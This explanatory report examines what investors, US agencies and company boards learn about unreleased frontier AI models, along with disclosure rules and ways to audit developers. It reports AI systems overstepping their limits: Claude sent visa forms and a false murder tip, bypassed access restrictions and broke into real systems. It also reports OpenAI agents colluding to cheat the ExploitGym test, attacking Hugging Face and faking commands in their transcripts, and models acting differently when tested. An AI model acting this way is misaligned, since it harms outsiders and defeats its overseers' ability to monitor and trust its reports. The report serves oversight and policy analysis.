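Anthropic also said that a specialist team tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that the results may lead the company to delay the model, limit who can use it, or keep it from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this process. Sharma adds that under Anthropic's separate safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on whether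 a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve that decision only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

### Two models that investors knew about

In April 2026, before it filed, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too risky for general release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reported that this was the first model the company had publicly judged this way, and thought the decision could benefit a company preparing to list. Investors learned from the announcement that Anthropic had an unusually powerful model. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to disclose a dangerous capability, even if it gives up sales by not releasing the model.

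In a second case, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic told the news site Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In the risk report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

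Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests several good reasons for not releasing Model 2. It might be too specialised to be useful to customers, or too dangerous, or Anthropic might worry that releasing it would speed up other companies' research.

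The reason a model is not released matters to an investor. A specialised research tool is mostly an internal expense that may pay off later, but if a model would sell well and is too dangerous to release, safety is limiting revenue. The model's score on a test of whether it can replace Anthropic's researchers also matters. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The score is direct evidence of how that plan is going.

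Investors could have read that evidence ten weeks before the prospectus appeared. Courts consider everything already public when they judge whether an omission was material, so Anthropic could not easily mislead the market about Model 2 by saying little more about it in the filing. That argument does not cover any model Anthropic trained after the August report.

### Did the prospectus play down the danger?

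Mills called the filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz thinks it played down the danger "quite a lot", because it mentions the threat to humanity only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. Both can be right, since the filing contains far more warnings than investors usually get but could still leave a reader believing that the company's leaders worry less than they do. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

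That gap concerns the consequences of AI in general, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic understated what any particular model could do. A private test result much more alarming than the company's public statements would be stronger evidence, but no such result is publicly known.

Investors also can't tell from a risk warning, however long, how likely the company thinks the harm is or what its latest test showed. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). A company could write that sentence whether it thought the chance was 1% or 50%, and whether its latest test was reassuring or alarming.

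Listing also changes how a developer can share such results. Under Regulation FD, a listed company that gives important information to selected investors must normally make it public too, so a fund manager can't get a private briefing on an unreleased model and then trade on it. The rule doesn't stop the company from briefing its own directors or the government.

Commercial partners are a more awkward case because some are also shareholders. Anthropic's filing creates a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners. These partners may need to know months in advance what a new model can do, to prepare their computers and products. Anthropic can tell them under a confidentiality agreement, but they then can't trade the shares until the information is public or out of date, so some might reasonably prefer to be told less.

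The threat of lawsuits also gives the developer a reason to say less. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A detailed account of a dangerous capability could help someone harmed by the model prove that the company knew about it. But if leaving it out made the remaining disclosure misleading, the omission could support a lawsuit by a shareholder who lost money. A cautious lawyer might settle on a long list of general warnings with few test results.

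## What does the US government learn about models that are not released?

No federal law requires a developer to tell the government that it has trained a new model, although securities law requires Anthropic to describe its business to investors. Officials learn most of what they know about unreleased models through developers' voluntary testing agreements and briefings.

The government briefly had a stronger rule. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to report on the most powerful models they were training and share their safety test results. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

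### How a model reaches the government

The industry's main point of contact for testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign agreements giving NIST access to major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers see capabilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

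By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not name these models, so they could all have been ones that outsiders already knew about. Anthropic, for example, had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier without releasing it for general use.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second route that focuses on hacking ability. The text, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

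1. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
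4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

These steps are voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly rules out using them to create a licensing requirement. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days of access would still be within the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order's criteria do look narrow, because they test for hacking and could miss a model that is excellent at designing biological viruses or doing AI research.

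### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. They finished the framework on time but did not publish it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. A White House official said the administration would not share something widely just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

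Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. This wording may be broader than the order's focus on hacking. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download.

The most important leaked detail for undisclosed models is when companies are asked to share them. At a meeting on 4 August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. The companies at the White House agreed, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

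Officials have a practical reason to wait, because an early version may change a lot before release, and testing it reveals less about what customers and criminals will eventually be able to use. But the developer's own staff use the early versions. If companies follow this advice, the government will learn least about a model during the months when only its developer has it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Conner cites the launch of GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, said it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government, and limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI launched the model broadly only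 after the administration agreed in July.

Conner is probably right that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind. But this kind of pressure depends on officials being able to delay a launch, so it doesn't work on a developer that plans to keep a model for its own researchers.

### The undisclosed-models loophole

The America First Policy Institute argues that undisclosed models escape both the order and the export controls. The order provides 30 days of access before a planned release, but some models have no planned release. According to a reportedly leaked copy, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing any controls. If so, Anthropic's foreign staff could have lost access to Mythos 5 while remaining free to use a better model.

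The institute's best argument is that a foreign intelligence service could steal a model the US government has never seen. The service would then have more advanced hacking tools than those American agencies use to defend their networks, and the agencies would not know what to prepare for. This danger exists as soon as the model can do the hacking, whether or not the developer plans to sell it.

How long the government goes without access to a new model depends partly on how far undisclosed models are ahead of public ones, which the institute estimated at about two months in early 2026. Suppose a laboratory's staff start using a model on 1 March, and the laboratory gives it to trusted partners on 20 April and to the public on 30 April. If the government gets the model a full 30 days before partners do, it receives it on 21 March, 20 days after the staff. Without the early release to partners,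 it would receive the model on 31 March, 30 days after the staff.

If the developer cooperates fully, the loophole lasts three or four weeks for a model on this schedule. A four-month lead would extend it to about three months. The two-month average lead is only rough, because a model that is never released has no release date from which to measure a lead. Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used heavily and the company did not intend to release, is an example.

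The institute recognises that the order's wording on models "under development" is the main difficulty for its argument. A developer can ask about such a model at any time, and the NSA can hardly say whether the model passes its tests unless somebody runs them. On a generous reading, the order therefore already allows the government to examine a model months before release. But the developer has to ask first, and under the separate clause on access, the timing is still counted back from a release date. The advice officials gave companies in August suggests that the officials are not using the generous reading.

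### Three ways to close it

The institute proposes three remedies. In the mildest, officials would interpret "under development" to mean that they get access as soon as a model matches or beats the company's best existing model. This needs no new legal power, but companies could still refuse.

A stricter remedy is for the President to require top companies to give that access. Requiring a company to hand over a model for testing is different from requiring a licence to release it, so this would not quite contradict the order. The President would still need legal authority from another source, as Biden found in the Defense Production Act.

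The institute also suggests regular reports, perhaps monthly, with test scores for the best undisclosed models, the computing power devoted to them and any known security weaknesses. Companies could send these reports voluntarily, or the President could require them.

Under all three, the trigger would be a model that equals or exceeds the company's own best level on the classified tests. The institute chose this so that a company could not avoid the rules by altering a model slightly or by saying it did not plan to release that version. But it could produce a large number of submissions. A laboratory that saves a slightly better version every week would have to submit 52 a year, more than CAISI had evaluated from the whole industry by May 2026 if its total was close to 40. Requiring a minimum improvement would help, but developers and officials could then argue about whether a model had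 improved enough, much as EcoHealth and NIH argued over tenfold viral growth.

Monthly reports look like the most practical of the three. The government would learn of a new model an average of 15 days after staff began using it, and never more than a month after. It would rely on the company's own scores, so a company could still report a low score from a test with weak elicitation. But officials who knew the model existed could ask to test it themselves.

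### What developers have told officials voluntarily

Anthropic briefed senior officials on the full capabilities of Mythos before its limited release in April 2026, the Miami Herald reported. The company publicly confirmed the briefing within about a week, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). No rule required the briefing, and the executive order did not yet exist. The institute therefore overstates its case when it writes that undisclosed models not covered by these policies are "entirely unknown" to the government.

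Anthropic continued to brief the government after the launch. It held sessions for the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, and later that month its executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee on how well Mythos finds software flaws (Washington Technology, *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*, 2026). Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

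These examples are evidence against the idea that developers routinely hide dangerous capabilities from the US government. However, each involved a model that the developer was about to release or had just released, when a briefing also helps to prepare the market and calm the authorities. The examples are much weaker evidence about models that a company intends to keep internal.

A briefing also reaches only some officials. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that in late April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect everything from banks to power plants, still had no access to Mythos Preview, although other agencies were using it. Anthropic could truthfully say that it had informed the government even though the country's main civilian cyber-defence agency could not try the model. Some of the fault may lie with the government,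 since *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

### Far stronger models inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer thought the models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

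OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the quoted replies, neither company denied having much stronger models or said what it had told the government about any such models.

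The story is limited as evidence because most of its sources were anonymous, many were worried about their employers' decisions, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Still, two dozen people are unlikely to all be wrong about whether such models exist, and public events support their account. An Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, using an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other problems.

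These proofs also show that a company can reveal a capability without releasing the model. Anyone in the government who read the news in November knew that Anthropic had a model capable of extraordinary mathematics. But they could not tell from this how good the model was at breaking into networks, which the NSA's tests would measure.

If the companies start keeping their best models to themselves, the executive order will matter less with each generation. The order is written for powerful models that will go to trusted partners and then to the public. Its timing is counted back from a release date, and a laboratory that sold only its models' results, such as new drugs or finished software, might never have one.

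### State and European duties

Some state and European rules do cover internal use. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow SB 53 closely, is due to take effect in January 2027. In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models.

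| Rule | Who receives the information | What it covers about internal use | Time allowed to report a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Nothing, unless the developer asks about a model under development | None set |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
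| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Catastrophic risk from internal use, on the Californian model | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | How the developer has used the model, including to build other models | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's reporting requirement is the closest to what the America First Policy Institute wants, but it is slow. If a company has each model for two months before releasing it and reports every three months, a third of its models will be on sale before the next summary is due.

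The law also requires the quarterly summaries only from developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Safe Superintelligence has no product and no revenue, so it does not have to send them, however capable its models become. The institute singles out the company, among others, because the government does not see its work.

The European report comes when a company puts a model on the EU market, and much of the internal use it describes has already happened by then. The European system probably doesn't cover a model that an American laboratory trains and uses only for its own research.

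None of these reports goes to the federal government automatically, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without the NSA learning anything. California may pass incident reports to federal agencies, but it must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need to see them.

California, at least, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. If a company knew that an internal model could take over a network on its own but sent the state a summary describing it as a modest coding assistant, it would be understating the model's capabilities to a regulator and could be fined up to $1 million.

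### What Anthropic did not know until September

A developer can also fail to inform the government because the developer itself does not know what its model has done. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including sending sensitive forms the model should not have sent and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

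Anthropic did not name the agencies, partly because they asked it not to, but officials supplied some of the details. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form. The department processed none of them. A Claude model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, but the tip ended up in a spam folder.

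| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic discovered it | When it told the body concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visa application | May 2026 | Late September | 8 October |
| False murder tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |
| 19 more visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October |

The dates of the tip come from Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026) and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police did not hear about it for 81 days. If Anthropic found it on 25 September, for example, 69 of those days passed before the company knew, and it took another 12 to tell the police.

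The two periods call for different remedies. During the first, Anthropic could not have reported anything, and only better monitoring would have helped. During the second, Anthropic had the information but had not yet given it to the police. Twelve days may or may not be a reasonable time to work out what happened and which organisations to call, but taking that long is a much smaller failing than hiding a known incident for almost three months.

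A developer can be at fault for not knowing something about its own model. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. A wider search found a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*). Anthropic disclosed it in September, after holding the record for about eight months without recognising what was in it. It found the case because it chose to look again, unlike a developer that avoids a test to keep the result unknown.

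Laws that count reporting deadlines from the discovery of an incident do little about slow detection. A developer that checks its records every week will face many more deadlines than one that checks once a year. California's 15-day deadline probably would not have applied to the October cases anyway, because the state's definition of a critical incident requires death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

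### The demand for immediate notice

The White House responded the same day Anthropic briefed it. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". It warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification.

The statement did not specify a penalty or cite a law that created the duty. It referred to the memorandum that leading companies had signed in September, which Trump had called only morally binding. The statement also did not define "immediately", the same omission that auditors criticised in NIH's handling of EcoHealth. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, will build a reporting system for early warnings of breaches,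 hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

This demand covers how models behave, so a developer could comply fully without revealing a new capability. Filling in a visa form takes no unusual skill, but the problem was that the model sent it. If a model takes over a replica of a company's network in a sealed test, as its testers asked, it has caused no incident. Unless Michael's system also covers test results, the government would learn about the unwanted form but not the successful attack.

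### What the government keeps from the public

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the US government knows because it releases little of what it learns. CAISI has published some of its more than 40 evaluations, such as one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025, but most have stayed private. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

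The most striking known result became public through Senator Mark Warner, who told a Senate committee on 11 June 2026 that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", citing the head of the NSA. Nearly two weeks later, an unnamed official confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

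The government had good reason not to publicise holes in its classified networks, but less reason to keep the whole testing framework secret. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling". In September a coalition of groups from across the political spectrum sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). They accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential but argued that Congress could not write sensible rules without seeing the standards already in use.

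Because of this secrecy, a lack of public information about a model is poor evidence that the government doesn't know about it. The NSA knew what Mythos had done to classified systems before the public learned of it from Warner. The government could also know more than the public about the models that Axios described in November.

### Concealment or a missing duty?

No public evidence shows a developer withholding a capability result from a federal office that was entitled to it. Most of the known gap in what the government learns exists because no office has that entitlement. A laboratory can train a model in March and use it privately until May without breaking any federal rule, and officials widened the gap by asking companies for models close to release. The incidents of 2026 added a smaller part, through poor detection and an October delay of between one and about two and a half weeks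 that Anthropic could have shortened.

Developers could still be concealing capabilities from the government. A developer might weaken its own tests before deciding whether to ask the NSA about a model, or describe a model to CAISI as an unremarkable experiment when its engineers knew it was more than that. Either would be concealment, even under a voluntary scheme, because the company would be giving officials a false impression that they might act on. There would be little evidence of this outside the company.

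A legal duty to report unreleased models would make it easier to tell whether a developer is concealing one. At present, a developer that says nothing about its best internal model may be hiding it, or may simply not be required to report it. If Congress passed one of the pending bills and required a report on every such model, an honest company would file one, and officials who later found an unreported model would have evidence of concealment.

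## How can a sponsor check what it is told?

A sponsor that doubts a developer's account of a model can ask for more detail in writing, run its own tests on the model, send in an evaluator, listen to the developer's staff, or rely on an auditor. Each option depends a little less on the developer's word than the one before, but in the United States the developer can still limit nearly all of them.

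### Written reports

A written report requires little from the sponsor and leaves the developer the most freedom. It shows what the developer is willing to formally claim, which matters if the claim later turns out to be false, but it won't reveal a test the developer left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings.

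A sponsor can learn more from a report by deciding its contents in advance. For example, a board could require a list of every dangerous-capability test staff have started since the last meeting, with the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget the model had in each. In Dye's model, a laboratory can hide a bad result only while the sponsor is unsure whether the result exists, and a compulsory list removes much of that doubt.

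The board could also ask the testers what they think a determined attacker could get the model to do. A tester who allowed the model only one attempt can truthfully write that it failed. But if the board asks for this estimate, that tester has to either lie or admit that more attempts might succeed.

### The sponsor's own tests

A sponsor that tests the model itself doesn't have to trust the developer's scores. Any customer can test a released model. Before release, a sponsor can test only the models it knows about, and the developer decides which version to hand over, whether to remove its safeguards, how many requests the tester can send and how long the access lasts. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access, down from 90 in earlier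 drafts.

A sponsor with full access to a model can still badly underestimate it by putting too little effort into elicitation. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, varying how many tokens (words or parts of words) they could use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off at the higher limit. This improvement required more money but no extra skill from the person running the attack.

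Repeated attempts can make an even bigger difference. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an openly available model a set of real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt worked. If a safety policy required stronger safeguards once a model could do half the tasks, the first score would fall well below the threshold and the second would exceed it, though both would be accurate.

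A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. It will fail a one-attempt test 95% of the time, but over 50 attempts it has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. A busy tester may report only the one-attempt result, even though the chance over many attempts matters more to an attacker who can retry easily.

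A sponsor can partly correct for this by testing the model with different numbers of attempts per task. If a model solves 20% of the tasks with one attempt, 30% with ten and 40% with a hundred, its score is still rising, and the tester should report 40% as a minimum. If the score stays at 30% even with many more attempts, the sponsor has better reason to treat that as the model's limit with those tools and instructions. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

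### An outside look at OpenAI's records

Evaluators who can read a developer's internal records may learn about models that no outsider can run. The most detailed recent example followed a hack in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

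OpenAI let two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what had happened. The three spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, questioned nine of its researchers, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' private reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

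They found that the agents had divided up the work of cheating on the test, and that some had given up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Together, the agents reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. A sponsor that tested one copy of the model at a time would have missed this.

The investigators also checked whether they had received the full record. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of intrusion. It later added a set of 1,196, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many of the transcripts had gaps,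 so they estimated that they had records of only a little over 90% of that activity.

A sponsor could use the same method elsewhere, for instance by picking random entries from a developer's computing records and asking for the test report that goes with each. If it checks 100 entries and finds a report for every one, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all entries lack a report. To hide an inconvenient test, the developer would have to remove it from both the computing records and the test reports.

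The investigation had serious limits, though, and most of them came from OpenAI:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the origins of the behaviour in training were all out of scope.
- The investigators could not run the main model, so they learned what it had done in one episode but could not test what else it could do.
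- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, apart from the general terms of the investigation. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they noted that it had cut some context about how the main model was trained and used.

The records were not fully reliable either. The agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI donated the roughly $400,000 of computing credits used for the analysis.

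OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants evaluators to have deeper access in future, so that they can search training data to see how often similar incidents occurred and ideally remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

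OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data. But no US law required it to let them in, and a company with something worse to hide could have refused.

### Evaluators a company could not refuse

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would take that choice away from developers by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares it with two other major proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the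 Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would do most to reveal undisclosed models. An evaluator who works in the building could see staff using a model that the company keeps for its own researchers, which a rule about approval before release doesn't clearly cover. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the middle of 2028. They would also need a right to see computing records and internal messages, since a company could otherwise let them in and show them very little.

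### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on employees to explain which records exist and what they mean. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Mikita Balesni worked on the company's own inquiry into the hack. About five weeks after the outside findings came out, OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

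Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason verbally, as "the way I communicated with METR", and did not explain which communication was at fault. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work, and that the IT department had not removed that access despite her request.

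OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that each had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it remained committed to outside evaluation. METR declined to comment.

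Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the violations were. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who gives trade secrets to an evaluator without permission, even if that person wants to make AI safer. But it may also call a conversation a breach of confidentiality because it didn't like the conversation. Neither side has suggested that OpenAI was hiding a capability from its board or investors.

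The three wrote in a letter that messages about their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but the fear they describe is plausible whichever account is true. An employee who sees an evaluator's main contact lose his job, and doesn't know which rule he broke, is safest saying as little as possible. The company and the evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, on who may discuss what. The agreement could also state that nobody will lose their job for an honest answer within those limits.

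Staff can tell a sponsor things that no document contains, such as that management postponed a test or that they privately believe a model is far better than its scores indicate. But each employee sees only part of the company, and some have grievances. The employer also controls their access to information, their pay and their jobs.

### Which employees does the law protect?

Whistleblower laws normally protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what a sponsor would want to know, such as a model's ability to take over a company's network, is not in itself illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that this gap affected the 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who asked in 2024 for a right to warn the public. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares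 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Federal protection specifically for AI workers was still a proposal when the article appeared in August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their officers and directors on it at least quarterly.

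This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers narrowed eligibility in late amendments, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. If management left an alarming hacking test result out of the board papers, the safety tester who ran the test could probably report the omission with protection, but an engineer who saw the result while working on something else probably could not. METR, an outside evaluator, is not among the recipients the law lists, so an employee who took the same concern there would probably not be protected.

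Federal securities law protects some other employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected fraud on shareholders, internally or to federal authorities. Since Anthropic's listing in November, the act has covered its employees who report that it misled investors about a model. OpenAI is still private, so its staff generally don't have this protection.

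### Auditors and the White House accord

An auditor doesn't have to wait for a worried employee to come forward. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is meant to give each company's board a regular supply of such checks. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

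1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

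The fourth layer matters most to a board that suspects management of filtering what it hears. Helen Toner and OpenAI's other directors relied on Sam Altman to tell them how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety committee had approved. Directors who also hear from an auditor can compare the auditor's account with management's. The auditor's reports could also include undisclosed models, because the first layer covers training.

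But an auditor who checks controls may never test a model. The auditor could correctly find that a laboratory runs all its planned tests and stores the results safely, while the directors still don't know that one result was alarming. The committee would have to ask for the results too.

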